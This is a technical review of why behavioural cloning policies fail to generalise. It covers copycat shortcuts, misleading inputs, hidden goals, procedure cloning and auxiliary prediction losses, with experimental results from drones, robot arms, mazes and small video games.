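The most familiar nuisance variable is the expert's previous action. Suppose a demonstration has 200 frames in which a car waits at a red light and then pulls away. The expert brakes until the light changes, then accelerates in every remaining frame. A policy that repeats the previous action is right in all but one frame (99.5%) without looking at the light. When this policy drives the car, it never pulls away, because its previous action is always to brake.

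Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. They expect it when the expert's actions change slowly and the policy can infer past actions from its observations. Two consecutive images may be enough for this.

They cloned experts for six simulated robots, giving each policy the current observation and the one before it. They then trained a separate network to predict each action from the previous nine. For all six robots, the clone's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. For a two-legged walking robot, the squared prediction error was 0.0046 for the clone and 0.0247 for the expert. Across robots, clones that were more predictable relative to their experts tended to earn less reward. Some clones for a running robot never started to move.

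A later paper by largely the same team explains why training might favour copying. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, suppose that copying gives a squared error of 1 in a fraction ε of frames, and no error elsewhere. Its mean squared error is then ε. The policy that drives best will not match the expert's actions exactly either. BC will favour copying over this policy if

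ε < the mean squared error of the policy that drives best.

In the traffic-light example, ε is 1/200, or 0.005. A policy that responds correctly to the light but is off by 0.1 in every frame has a mean squared error of 0.01, twice that of copying. Copying therefore has the lower training loss, although only the other policy gets the car moving. The paper acknowledges that this isn't a full proof, because some other policy might drive well and have a lower loss than copying.

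By this argument, training should give more weight to the frames where copying fails. An experiment tested this in a driving simulator with dense traffic. The table shows the percentage of test drives each policy completed.

| Policy | Car's speed included | Car's speed withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Current image only | 42.7 | 9.2 |
| Current and past images | 33.0 | 25.7 |
| Current and past images, reweighted frames | 43.4 | 36.8 |

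Adding past images made the policy worse when it already knew the car's speed. The policy with past images made larger errors than the one that saw only the current image in frames where the expert changed its action, and smaller errors elsewhere. Reweighting raised success by about 10 points without changing the data or the inputs, which is fairly direct evidence that these rare frames were the problem. When the policy didn't know the speed, past images helped even without reweighting, so extra information isn't harmful in itself.

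Limited data doesn't fully explain such results. On OCBench, Park and Levine gave policies a history of past states and trained them on a continuous stream of new demonstrations. The history lowered the prediction error but could hurt performance. They suggest that these policies may be copying, or that a longer input gives the policy more ways to end up somewhere unfamiliar, but they don't decide between the two.

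### Swapping the inputs of a drone

Changing one input at a time shows more directly what a policy relies on. In *Aero-VPA*, Lee (November 2026) cloned an expert that flew a simulated drone through forests. The policy trained on about 5.5 million frames and received a camera image with depth, the direction of the goal, the drone's measured velocity and the last velocity command. Its median error was 0.02 metres per second on held-out frames from the expert's flights, but it failed all 60 test missions.

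For the swap test, Lee took a frame from the expert's flights, replaced one input with its value from another frame, and measured how much the policy's command changed. For scale, the expert's commands in two different frames differed by a median of 1.13 m/s. The table shows the median change in m/s. A dash means Lee withheld the input or did not report the result.

| Policy | Last command swapped | Velocity swapped | Image swapped | Goal swapped |
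|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| BC without the last command | – | 1.17 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| One round of DAgger | 0.96 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Three rounds of DAgger, without the last command or velocity | – | – | 0.43 | 0.42 |

The BC policy's output mostly followed the last command. When that input was swapped for one from another frame, the output was within 0.31 m/s of the right command for that other frame. Changing where the drone was supposed to go had almost no effect. When Lee withheld the last command, the policy copied the measured velocity instead. In the expert's data, each command is within about 0.02 m/s of the one before, so copying the last command is about as accurate as the policy itself.

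Most frames come from stretches where nothing needs to change, so these medians don't rule out that the policy sometimes uses its camera. After one round of DAgger, the policy still copied on the expert's frames, but on states from its own flights, swapping the image changed the command by 1.41 m/s or more in a tenth of cases. This policy completed 21.1% of 180 missions. Data from the policy's own states therefore helped, which is consistent with missing states being part of the problem, but it did not remove the shortcut.

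Removing both shortcuts made the policy use the image and the goal, but it still completed only 24 of the 180 missions and had a median error of 0.31 m/s on expert frames (last row). Lee trained each version once, so small differences between versions may be due to chance. The results still show clearly enough that a policy can predict the expert's actions almost perfectly while nearly ignoring its goal.

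In some designs, the usual loss makes copying unavoidable. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* describes a network that can reproduce part of its training target exactly by copying one of its inputs. More data would not remove this shortcut, because copying would still reproduce that part exactly.

### Irrelevant inputs that resemble the goal

An input can be misleading without matching the goal exactly. Christie, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Inner Product Regularization for Imitation Learning*, tested policies that had to move a point to one of two goals in a four-dimensional space. Each policy received 16 numbers, including the point's position, both goals, a switch whose sign selected the goal, and some irrelevant numbers. Each irrelevant number had a correlation of 0.9 with a coordinate of the selected goal in the demonstrations, but this correlation was absent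 in the tests.

The table shows how far from the goal the point ended up, on average, when each coordinate started between −10 and 10.

| Type of policy | BC | BC with InneR |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 7.0 | 3.2 |
| Diffusion policy | 5.2 | 2.7 |

InneR, the paper's new method, penalises a policy for reacting to a change in an input in one situation but ignoring the same change in a similar one. It groups situations by which inputs the policy is already sensitive to, so the relevant inputs can still differ between groups. Allowing this difference matters here because the switch determines which goal the policy should use.

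The errors in the table are not due to the correlation alone. With the same 400 demonstrations, the ordinary BC network did not master the task even when the irrelevant numbers were pure noise. The ambiguity is also less severe than in the two-input example, because the exact goal is among the inputs and the irrelevant numbers only approximate it. Enough demonstrations should therefore favour the real goal. In a simpler version with one goal and pure noise, BC got within one unit of the goal, but it needed 400 demonstrations with the ordinary network and 100 with InneR.

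More common regularisers, which make the policy less sensitive to all its inputs, did worse than plain BC. The two-input example shows how this can happen, since the perfect fit with the smallest weights relies mostly on the background. InneR would not fix that example either. A linear policy reacts to each input the same way in every situation, so InneR's penalty is zero whatever the weights are. It can help only when a policy's reliance on the wrong inputs varies between similar situations.

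On a real robot arm, InneR raised a diffusion policy's average success rate across three tasks from 18% to 57%. All these policies, including the one on the real arm, took measured quantities such as object positions as input, so the results don't show whether the method would work on raw images.

### When the goal is hidden

In the examples so far, the policy had the information it needed but relied on something else. A different problem can arise when developers pretrain an encoder on demonstrations of many tasks whose goals don't appear in the observations. Brandfonbrener, Nachum and Bruna (2023) compared several ways of training such an encoder in *Inverse Dynamics Pretraining Learns Good Representations for Multitask Imitation*. They then froze each encoder and trained a small policy on its features, using a few demonstrations of a single task.

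The paper gives an extreme example in which pretraining with BC teaches the encoder nothing. Let s be the true state, a vector of length 1 that an ideal encoder could compute from the observation o. The expert's action is

a = cs,

where c is a rotation that represents the hidden task. The expert knows c, but the dataset doesn't include it, and every rotation is equally likely.

In two dimensions, s is a direction on a circle. Suppose s points at 30 degrees. If the hidden task is a rotation of 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, the expert's action points at 30, 120, 210 or 300 degrees. These four actions average to zero. If the task can be any rotation, with all rotations equally likely, the action is equally likely to point in any direction, wherever s points. So P(a | o) is the same for every observation.

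With squared error, the best prediction is the average action, which is always zero. An encoder that turns every image into the same features can therefore reach the lowest possible loss, even with unlimited data. A policy trained on these features could not respond to anything in the image, even after the developers chose a single task.

*Inverse dynamics* pretraining avoids this by predicting the action from the observations before and after it. The paper assumes that the next state is

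s′ = As + Ba,

where the matrices A and B describe the physics. If B is invertible, the action is

a = B⁻¹(s′ − As).

The hidden rotation c no longer appears, because it affects which action the expert chooses but not what happens once that action is fixed. In the simplest case, where A and B leave vectors unchanged, the action is s′ − s. An encoder that gave every image the same features could not provide this difference, so it would have a high loss. To predict the action well, the encoder has to represent the state, at least up to a linear transformation. This still works when the physics is noisy, as long as inverting B doesn't amplify the noise too much.

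BC learns nothing useful here even with unlimited data, so this failure is different from memorising a small dataset. The argument applies only when the goal is hidden, so it doesn't explain why a policy fails on a single task whose goal is visible in the image.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested the methods on six simulated datasets. In one, where a point moved to hidden goals, the encoder trained on 1,000 demonstrations, each with its own goal, and the final policy then learned from two demonstrations of a single goal. Averaged over the six datasets, inverse dynamics was the only pretraining method that consistently beat training from scratch on the final task's images. It was not the best on every dataset, and most methods performed about the same on several.

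A comparison of the datasets supports the explanation. Inverse dynamics did much better than BC on the three datasets where the first image didn't reveal the task. The gap largely disappeared on the other three, where the first image did reveal it, for instance through the initial position of a door and its lock. The two groups also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hidden goals.

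BC's features were also useful in practice. Of the encoders tested, BC and inverse dynamics produced the features that gave the best results for recovering the simulator's true state. This makes sense because the expert's actions usually depend on the scene even when the goal is hidden. For example, a gripper above a block may need to go down and grasp it wherever the block is supposed to end up.

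Inverse dynamics also has a weakness when the goal is visible. Suppose a coloured marker shows where a block should go. The marker helps to predict what the expert will do, but it adds little once the network has two images that show how the gripper moved. Training on this loss therefore does little to make the encoder represent the marker's position, even though the final policy will need it.

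## What did the procedure cloning experiments find?

When the expert is a program, developers can record its goal directly instead of relying on a network to infer it from the expert's actions. The sweeping script works out where to send the spatulas before it moves them, so an extra line of code can save that position with each action. Yang and colleagues compared two ways of training on such records. Auxiliary BC predicts the saved values as an extra output. *Procedure cloning*, which they introduced, predicts the saved values first and then computes the action from those predictions. They tested both methods and plain BC on the sweeping task, mazes, a simulated walking robot and five small video games.

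### Three models of the same demonstrations

Let x be whatever the expert's program saved, so that each training example consists of an observation o, an intermediate value x and an action a. (The paper writes s for the policy's input.) The three methods model different probabilities:

- BC models only the action: π(a | o).
- Auxiliary BC models the action and x separately: π(a | o) · p(x | o).
- Procedure cloning models x and lets the action depend on it: p(a | x, o) · p(x | o).

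The loss is the mean of minus the logarithm of these expressions. For procedure cloning, this gives

L = mean over (o, x, a) of [−log p(a | x, o) − log p(x | o)].

Auxiliary BC has the same second term, but its first term is −log π(a | o), without the x.

During training, the part of the network that predicts the action receives the expert's recorded x. When the policy acts on its own, there is no such record, so this part receives the policy's prediction of x instead. Errors in that prediction therefore carry over to the action. If the policy predicts the centre of the pile three centimetres too far left, the spatulas will probably land three centimetres too far left.

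Auxiliary BC's formula assumes that a and x are independent given o. Yang and colleagues argue that this assumption is wrong when the expert computes a from x. But when o determines x exactly, as the map of a maze determines every step of a search through it, a and x are both fixed functions of o, and all the formulas can describe the expert perfectly. Any advantage of procedure cloning in such a task has to come from how the networks generalise from limited data, which a later section examines.

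An expert's computation can also have several steps. With three saved steps, procedure cloning models

p(x₀ | o) · p(x₁ | x₀, o) · p(x₂ | x₀, x₁, o) · p(a | x₀, x₁, x₂, o),

and longer computations continue in the same way. If each step contains everything that the next one needs, a shorter form is enough:

p(x₀ | o) · p(x₁ | x₀) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(a | x₂).

In the shorter form, the observation can influence the action only through the chain of predicted steps. Yang and colleagues recommend this form when demonstrations are scarce, because the longer form needs more data. They used it for the mazes and the longer form for the video games.

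### The baseline for the sweeping task

Every policy in the sweeping comparison used the loss from implicit BC, the method of Florence and colleagues that scores candidate actions. Its network takes an observation and a candidate action and outputs a single number, the *energy* E(o, a). Training should give the expert's action a lower energy than other actions. For each example, the method therefore draws random actions ã as counter-examples and computes

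q = e^(−E(o, a)) / [e^(−E(o, a)) + sum over ã of e^(−E(o, ã))].

The loss is −log q. If the expert's action and three counter-examples all have the same energy, q is 0.25 and the loss is 1.39. If the expert's action has an energy of 1 and each counter-example has an energy of 3, q rises to 0.71 and the loss falls to 0.34. In use, the policy computes the energy of many candidate actions and takes the one with the lowest.

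Random candidates cover a twelve-dimensional space very thinly. On a toy particle-steering task, drawing all of an action's numbers at once stopped working beyond five dimensions. For the sweeping task, Florence and colleagues therefore chose the numbers one at a time. A separate model for each number received the image features and the numbers already chosen, and compared 1,024 candidates. Yang and colleagues could easily add procedure cloning to this design by putting the goal's coordinates at the front of the sequence, so that their policy chooses the coordinates before the twelve numbers of the action.

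Implicit BC was a strong baseline. With 1,000 demonstrations, it moved 78.2% of the particles into the bowls, compared with 63.9% for squared-error BC. Florence and colleagues think this is partly because the expert switches abruptly between actions, for example from scooping to lifting. Near such a switch, a squared-error network tends to output an action between the two, while implicit BC chooses the lowest-energy action, which can jump from one to the other.

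The implicit loss also helped networks locate things in images. In the green-dot test from the first section, with few training images, the implicit version's squared error on new images was between a tenth and a hundredth of the other network's. So procedure cloning's baseline was already fairly good at generalising to new positions, at least in simple pictures.

### The sweeping results

Yang and colleagues trained policies on 10, 100 and 1,000 demonstrations, with ten runs per variant. Each demonstration of this task lasts 700 steps, so the smallest dataset has about 7,000 steps but only ten starting arrangements of the particles. They tested the policies on arrangements generated from random seeds that the training data did not use.

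The intermediate value x was a single goal point that changed during the demonstration. It was the particles' geometric centre while the expert was heading for the pile, and the position of the chosen bowl while the expert was carrying a load. Because x depended on the expert's stage in the task and its choice of bowl, predicting x well required the network to learn some of the expert's decisions as well as where things were.

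The team also trained a third kind of BC on randomly cropped, shifted and zoomed images. According to the paper, all three BC variants quickly overfitted to the training images, while procedure cloning generalised much better. Auxiliary BC overfitted even though it trained on the same goal coordinates as procedure cloning. To give every method the benefit of early stopping, the team then took its highest evaluation score at any point in training. Procedure cloning still scored higher than all the BC variants, reaching 83.9% with 1,000 demonstrations. The paper compares this with 78.2% for implicit BC, which it calls the previous state of the art.

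The gap of 5.7 percentage points amounts to only about three more particles in the bowls per attempt, since the task has 50 to 60 particles. The two percentages may also come from different procedures. The 78.2% matches the figure that Florence and colleagues had published, an average over three trained models with ten rollouts each and a standard deviation of 2.7 points. Florence and colleagues don't mention picking the best checkpoint, which pushes a score upwards. Yang and colleagues also trained implicit BC themselves, but they show its early-stopped score only as a bar in a chart. They show auxiliary BC's score the same way, so the paper gives no number for the comparison with auxiliary BC, which matters most here.

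*Implicit Kinematic Policies* (Ganapathi, Florence and colleagues, 2022) had reported a score above 78.2% on the same task two months before the procedure cloning preprint, also with 1,000 demonstrations. Its method changed only how actions are represented to the network. A robot arm's movement can be described by the position and orientation of its tip or by the angles of its joints, and the first can be calculated from the second.

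| Description of the action | Particles in the bowls (%) |
|---|---|
| Joint angles | 44.3 ± 3.2 |
| Tip positions and orientations | 79.4 ± 2.1 |
| Both | 85.9 ± 1.5 |

The middle row is ordinary implicit BC and comes close to the earlier 78.2%, which suggests that the baseline is reproducible. The policy in the last row scores two points above procedure cloning without ever seeing a goal coordinate, so a gain of this size evidently doesn't require access to the expert's goals. Sweeping requires the spatulas to stay level with each other and with the table, which is a simple pattern in tip positions but a complicated one in joint angles. The two improvements are compatible, but none of these papers tried them together.

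The evidence of overfitting is also incomplete. The curves show how well each policy did on new arrangements over up to 500,000 training steps. For this task, the paper doesn't show how well the policies did on the arrangements they had trained on, which would be the direct test of overfitting. Florence and colleagues trained the same architecture for a million steps. If their 78.2% comes from the end of that training, implicit BC held up much better in their experiments than the newer curves suggest, but they don't say which checkpoint they evaluated.

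The variant with altered images was probably a weak baseline. Its random shifts moved the picture by up to 10% in each direction, or nearly 10 of 96 pixels. A pile that appears 10 pixels further left needs a different action, and the paper doesn't mention adjusting the actions to match. If the team left them unchanged, the shifts trained the network to ignore small differences in position that matter for the task.

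Implicit BC is also a dated baseline. *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026) describes diffusion policies as significantly better than earlier methods on manipulation tasks that involve a lot of contact. We therefore can't tell from an improvement over implicit BC how much predicted coordinates would improve a current policy.

### Searching a maze

The results in mazes were far clearer. The policy received a grid showing the walls, the goal and its own position, and could move up, down, left or right. The expert used *breadth-first search*, which explores outwards from the start, one step at a time, until it reaches the goal.

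In the small example below, the agent starts at the bottom left. Each letter shows the move by which the search first reached that cell (U for up, R for right).

| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| U | R | R (goal) |
| U | wall | wall |
| start | R | R |

The search first reaches the cell directly above the start and the cell directly to the right of the start. In the second step, it reaches the top-left and bottom-right corners. The bottom-right corner is a dead end, so the third step adds only the top-middle cell, and the fourth reaches the goal. The search then backtracks from the goal to the start, marking each cell on the path with the move to make from there. The start gets the mark U, so the expert's action is to go up.

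The team saved the whole grid of marks after each search or backtracking step. The example would produce eight such grids after the original map. A convolutional network, a common type of image network, learned to turn each grid into the next one. In a new maze, the policy starts from the map and applies this network repeatedly until the grid has a backtracking mark at the agent's current position. It then makes the move shown there. If this takes too long, it moves at random.

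In the main comparison, the team trained the policies on 5, 10, 20 or 40 mazes, with one demonstration in each, and tested them from random starting points in ten new mazes. Plain BC never reached the goal in mazes of 32 by 32 cells. Auxiliary BC and BC with altered images did better than plain BC in 16 by 16 mazes but not in the larger ones. Procedure cloning generalised to new mazes of both sizes, and the paper's introduction reports a 100% success rate for it.

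For the mazes, Yang and colleagues do show results on the training layouts, including BC's near-perfect scores from the first section. However, a caption in the appendix qualifies the main text by limiting these scores to datasets with many demonstrations. The appendix covers 1, 4 and 16 demonstrations per maze. With only one, much of a training maze would be unfamiliar too, because the agent starts at a random point. But with more demonstrations, BC mastered its training mazes and still generalised poorly, so the evidence for overfitting holds.

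For the mazes, the team evaluated each policy every 10,000 steps over 500,000 steps of training and averaged the last three evaluations, so picking a lucky checkpoint can't explain the result. Using the final evaluations could put BC at a disadvantage if its performance peaked early, but the paper doesn't report early-stopped maze scores.

In a chain of predictions, errors in one grid could spoil all the later ones. The appendix examines this in mazes of 16 by 16 cells by comparing the accuracy of single steps with that of the final action. The accumulated error became negligible once the policy had trained on about ten mazes. Procedure cloning also did much better than the alternatives when trained on mazes of narrow tunnels and tested on mazes that were open or contained only blocks. Because this is a larger change than a new tunnel layout, the result suggests that the network had learned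 something close to the search itself.

### Does repeated computation explain the maze result?

Procedure cloning uses far more computation per move than BC in these experiments. Its network has five layers, each covering a window of 3 by 3 cells, so one pass can carry information only five cells in any direction. BC's convolutional layers have the same reach, and its dense layers then have to combine the results from the whole maze into one action. Procedure cloning can apply its layers up to 100 times before each move, so information can travel from one end of the maze to the other. The computation in each pass is also simple, because whether the search reaches a cell depends only on the cell's neighbours.

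BC might therefore have failed because its network was badly suited to long searches. Two experiments in the appendix tried other networks. Larger convolutional and dense networks didn't generalise any better, so the problem wasn't simply size. A value iteration network, an earlier design that repeats a small planning computation inside the policy but learns only from the expert's actions, also failed to generalise, even with 10, 20 or 40 rounds of planning, depending on the size of the maze.

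The second experiment is fairly good evidence that repeating a computation isn't enough without labels for its steps, at least with this little data. The design's developers trained it on 5,000 mazes with seven demonstrations each, while this experiment used at most 40 mazes. With thousands of mazes, learning from the actions alone might have worked.

Procedure cloning also receives much more supervision than plain BC. The expert's choice among four moves gives the network at most two bits of information, while a saved grid for a 32 by 32 maze has 1,024 cells, and there are many grids for every move. This could explain much of procedure cloning's lead over plain BC. It doesn't explain the lead over auxiliary BC, because the published version of the paper states explicitly that auxiliary BC received the same grids.

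### The walking robot

The next experiment put a simulated four-legged robot, the Ant, into mazes of 10 by 10 and 13 by 13 cells. The policy had to control the robot's eight joints as well as find a route to the goal. The expert used breadth-first search to choose a nearby point to walk to, and a separate controller to move the legs. Procedure cloning imitated the search as before, then passed the predicted point and the robot's joint measurements to a second network, which chose the action. The BC policies received the same kind of information all at once, including the map and the locations of the robot and the goal.

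Procedure cloning did consistently better than plain BC in new mazes. Predicting the search grids as an auxiliary objective (auxiliary BC) and altering the map images both helped less. In the appendix's results, auxiliary BC and procedure cloning had similar success in the mazes they had trained on, so the gap between them in new mazes comes from generalisation, not from auxiliary BC failing to learn the task.

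The second network makes the cause harder to identify. It only had to learn to walk to a nearby point, which is the same skill in every maze, while the auxiliary BC policy was not split into two parts this way. A network with the same two parts but no labels for the search would have shown how much the split itself contributed.

### Small video games

MinAtar is a set of five simplified Atari games played on a 10 by 10 grid. The expert was a program similar to AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system. Before each move, it ran 500 simulations of possible futures, concentrating on moves that looked promising. This technique, *Monte Carlo tree search*, needs a simulator of the game.

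A full record of 500 simulations would be unwieldy, so the team kept only the result of the search. The policy first predicted what the game would look like 15 steps later if the expert's plan worked out. It then predicted the planned moves in reverse order, from that future situation back to the present, so its last prediction was the move to make now. Predicting several future situations and sequences of moves worked better, so the team used that version.

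The main results come from ten demonstrations per game, except in Freeway. BC learned Freeway well from one demonstration, so the team made it harder by keeping only the first 50 moments of a single demonstration. The tests used new random seeds and added one of two complications, neither of which was present when the expert trained. The first, used in all five games, was a 10% chance that the game would ignore the chosen move and repeat the previous one. The second, used in three games, was difficulty that increased over time.

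According to the main text, procedure cloning generalised best in every game and setting. The appendix, which varies the number of demonstrations, has the more cautious claim that it "generally provides gains over BC". The paper gives the scores only as plotted lines, so it is hard to tell how large the gains are. Procedure cloning also beat the search program itself when moves could repeat, but the authors had not tuned the search extensively for that condition.

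These games are the weakest evidence about the value of the expert's intermediate steps, because the two methods also used different networks. Procedure cloning used a transformer to predict the sequence of moves, while the BC policies used a convolutional network followed by two dense layers. A transformer trained on the expert's moves alone would have been a fairer comparison for measuring the value of those steps.

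### Separating the prediction from the network

Auxiliary BC is the most informative baseline because it uses the same labels as procedure cloning. Unlike auxiliary BC, procedure cloning lets the action depend on the prediction. But the two policies also differ in other ways in most of the experiments, so a difference in their results may not come from that dependence alone.

| Task | Intermediate value | Network for procedure cloning | Network for BC |
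|---|---|---|---|
| Sweeping | Coordinates of the current goal | Implicit BC's network, with the coordinates first in its sequence | Implicit BC's network |
| Maze | Grids from the search | Convolutional layers, applied repeatedly | Convolutional and dense layers, applied once |
| Walking robot | Grids from the search, leading to a nearby point | The maze network, then a separate network for the legs | One network for the map and all measurements |
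| MinAtar | A future image and the moves leading to it | Convolutional network and transformer | Convolutional and dense layers |

The sweeping experiment comes closest to a controlled comparison, and it is the most relevant to this report's question because its intermediate value is the position of a goal. But the paper doesn't describe where auxiliary BC's coordinate prediction branched off from the rest of the network, or how heavily its loss was weighted relative to the action loss. A badly chosen weight could make auxiliary BC look worse than it is.

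It is also unclear whether procedure cloning's action could still depend directly on the image. The main text describes an action computed from the predicted coordinates and the positions and orientations of the arms' tips, and doesn't mention the image. The appendix describes the coordinates as extra predictions at the start of implicit BC's sequence, in which every prediction also receives the image features. If the main text's description is correct, the background can affect the action only through the coordinates, but if the appendix's is correct, the policy could choose its action from anything else in the image without using the coordinates.

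A simple experiment could have settled how much the order matters. The sweeping network chooses numbers one after another, so the team could have moved the coordinates from the front of the sequence to the end. The model would then be

p(a | o) · p(x | a, o).

This version would have the same labels, the same loss and almost the same amount of computation, but the action could no longer depend on the predicted coordinates. If it overfitted like auxiliary BC, the order would be the likely cause. The paper doesn't report this test. It also doesn't report a test that replaces the predicted coordinates with the true ones, which would show whether the remaining failures come from locating the goal or from acting on it.

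### Where the labels come from

Procedure cloning requires a record of the intermediate values, which is harder to get for some tasks than others. For sweeping, the values came from the script and the simulator's exact object positions. On a real table, developers would need markers on the objects, human annotation or a separate vision system to get these values.

The maze labels add no information to the policy's input, because anyone with the map can run the search, but they save the network from having to discover the search. The MinAtar labels are an intermediate case. The expert's plan came from its search, but moves in the training games had no random effects, so each demonstration already contained the expert's next 15 moves and the situation they led to. These can differ from the original plan, since the expert searched again before every move, but they would probably have been a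 reasonable substitute that didn't require access to the expert's program.

Yang and colleagues suggest that human demonstrators could explain how they reached their decisions, but all of their experts were programs. They also note that predicting the intermediate steps takes extra computation, and that developers have to decide how to represent the expert's algorithm, which may take some trial and error for a new task. The sweeping task needed only the coordinates of one point, so both drawbacks should be much smaller there than in the mazes.

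## When does predicting extra quantities alongside the action improve generalisation?

In the procedure cloning experiments, auxiliary BC helped in small mazes but still overfitted in the sweeping task. Other researchers have varied which quantity the network predicts and the weight on the extra loss, and their results range from large improvements to large drops in performance.

### The joint loss

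A network for auxiliary BC has three sets of weights: φ in the encoder, θ in the action head, which turns the features into an action, and ψ in the auxiliary head, which turns the same features into the extra prediction. Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning*, write the loss as

L = L_BC(θ, φ) + α L_aux(φ, ψ),

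where α sets the weight of the extra prediction. Each training step then works as follows:

1. The encoder computes features for a batch of observations, and both heads make their predictions.
2. The action head's weights change to reduce L_BC. The auxiliary loss has no effect on them.
3. The auxiliary head's weights change to reduce L_aux. The action loss has no effect on them.
4. The encoder's weights move in the direction −(g_BC + α g_aux), where g_BC and g_aux are the gradients of the two losses with respect to φ.

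Developers can discard the auxiliary head after training, so the extra prediction can affect the robot's behaviour only through the weights that both losses share. *When to Switch* (2026) trains a head to predict when a robot's movement will reach its next transition. Training this head raised success even when the policy didn't use its prediction. The head worked worst when it was attached where its gradient didn't reach the features used to generate actions.

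A variation on the earlier two-input policy shows how the encoder can change. Let g again be the goal's position and b the position of a background object. This time the object is always on the same side as the goal but at an unrelated distance, and the expert's action is just "left" or "right". The encoder outputs a single number,

z = w₁g + 3w₂b.

The sign of z is enough to choose the action, so BC can succeed using b alone. But predicting g exactly from z requires w₂ = 0. The extra loss therefore favours an encoder that uses the goal, so the policy still works when the background object moves to the other side.

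This guarantee no longer holds if the encoder can output two numbers. It can then pass g to the auxiliary head and b to the action head, which leaves the policy as fragile as before. Tests of π0.5 with moved objects showed that a network can encode the goal's position without basing its action on it.

### Choosing the weight

At α = 0, the policy is ordinary BC. When α is very small, the auxiliary objective barely changes the encoder, but the auxiliary head may still learn to predict the extra quantities from information already in the features. A low auxiliary loss therefore doesn't prove that the auxiliary objective has improved the features.

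When α is too large, the encoder mostly serves the extra prediction. For a small step of size η, the encoder's update changes the action loss by approximately

−η(‖g_BC‖² + α g_BC · g_aux).

If the action and auxiliary gradients conflict, their dot product is negative. For example, if g_BC = (1, 0) and g_aux = (−2, 1), the first-order change in the action loss is −η(1 − 2α), where η is the learning rate and α is the weight on the auxiliary loss. The encoder's update therefore increases the action loss for any α above 0.5.

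The right weight also depends on the units of the prediction error. An error of 10 pixels adds 100 to a squared loss, while the same error expressed as 0.02 metres adds 0.0004. A weight that works in one paper may therefore be far too large or too small in another.

Some methods divide a fixed total weight between the two losses. Machado and Antonelo (2026), in *Diffusion-2BC*, trained a diffusion policy for driving with the loss

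(1 − α) L_diffusion + α L_regression,

where the auxiliary head predicts the expert's action directly. As α approaches 1, the diffusion part, which actually drives the car, gets almost no training. They used a fixed α of 0.3 in one experiment and reduced it from 1 to 0.01 during training in another, but didn't compare weights systematically.

### Why an extra prediction might help

Researchers have proposed several reasons for a benefit, and these lead to different predictions:

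- **More information per image.** Like the saved search grids in the mazes, an extra target gives the network more to learn from each image than the action alone. If this is the reason, the benefit should be largest when demonstrations are scarce.
- **Task-relevant features.** Predicting a quantity that matters for the task makes the encoder represent it. If so, the choice of quantity should matter a great deal, and predicting irrelevant details could do harm.
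- **Regularisation.** Any additional demand leaves the encoder less freedom to fit accidents of the training images. If this is the main reason, the content of the prediction should matter little, and other regularisers should work about as well.

Machado and Antonelo's method adds a loss for predicting the expert's action, which the diffusion loss already uses. On a toy benchmark where several answers are valid, the extra loss still reduced the diffusion policy's error by about 10%. Since the extra target adds no new information, the gain may come from the gradient reaching the encoder more easily.

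*VLAFlow* (2026) tests the regularisation explanation more directly. Its network learns to describe the robot's actions in language as well as to perform them. One experiment shuffled the descriptions within each batch, which kept the kind of extra task and its weight the same but made the answers wrong. Success fell markedly in several tests outside the training distribution, so the content of the descriptions mattered. However, training on wrong answers may itself do harm, so the experiment doesn't rule out a contribution from regularisation.

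### Targets that need no labels

A *self-supervised* target can be computed from the recorded images and actions alone. An oracle target, such as an object's position, requires a simulator, extra sensors or annotation.

*An Empirical Investigation of Representation Learning for Imitation* (Chen, Toyer et al., 2022) tested five self-supervised objectives on ten tasks, with at least five training runs per setting. The baseline was BC with altered training images, because earlier work in reinforcement learning had found that altering images could work as well as more complicated methods. The table shows scores on four tasks for four of the objectives when trained together with BC. Scores are comparable only within a row.

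| Task | BC | BC, altered images | Reconstruct the image | Predict the next image | Infer the action between two images | Match consecutive images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot | 617 | 690 | 724 | 723 | 716 | 716 |
| Fruitbot game, new levels | 2.2 | 13.7 | 10.4 | 10.9 | 3.3 | 6.4 |
| Miner game, new levels | 0.8 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Moving a block to a corner | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

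All the objectives helped on the running robot task, but that task hardly tests generalisation. On new levels of the two games, all of them did worse than the baseline. Altering the images improved BC a lot in both games, which fits the idea that many benefits of auxiliary objectives come from regularisation, which simpler methods can also provide. But on a task where a robot finger spins an object, altering the images reduced the score from 940 to 730, probably because rotating the image changes which action is right.

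How the objectives are combined with BC also matters. On the block task, inverse dynamics (inferring the action between two images) scored 0.30 when trained together with BC, but 0.83 when used first, followed by training with BC alone. The low score is therefore more likely due to interference between the two losses, or a badly chosen weight, than to the objective being useless for this task.

Chen and colleagues suggest that general objectives capture what is visually prominent, while the correct action often depends on small details. In the block task's environment, turning the robot by a few degrees can change the correct action from left to right. In a platform game, an encoder trained to recognise altered copies of the same image responded mainly to the background and much less to obstacles and gold.

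### Predicting the distant future

Lawson and colleagues designed an objective for one kind of generalisation, in which a policy receives a goal as input and must reach it by combining parts of different demonstrations. Suppose some demonstrations lead from A to B and others from B to C. BC has no training example that starts at A with C as the goal. But if the encoder gives B and C similar features, a policy at A with C as its goal may start by heading for B, which it has learned to do.

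Their method, BYOL-γ, trains the network to predict its own features for a later state. The state lies k steps ahead, where

P(k) = (1 − γ)γ^(k−1), for k = 1, 2, 3, …

The average distance is 1/(1 − γ) steps. With γ = 0.99 it would be 100 steps, while γ = 0 always gives the next state. An encoder could make this prediction trivial by giving every state the same features. Treating the later features as fixed targets during training works against this, as does the BC loss, which requires features that distinguish between states.

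In the navigation tests, the training demonstrations covered at most four cells of a maze, and the test routes were longer. The table shows average success rates in per cent. The environments with images include one manipulation environment.

| Extra objective | Measured state as input | Images as input |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 34 |
| Predict features of the next state | 23 | 32 |
| BYOL-γ | 33 | 37 |
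| Contrastive learning over time | 26 | 28 |
| Temporal-difference learning | 32 | 31 |

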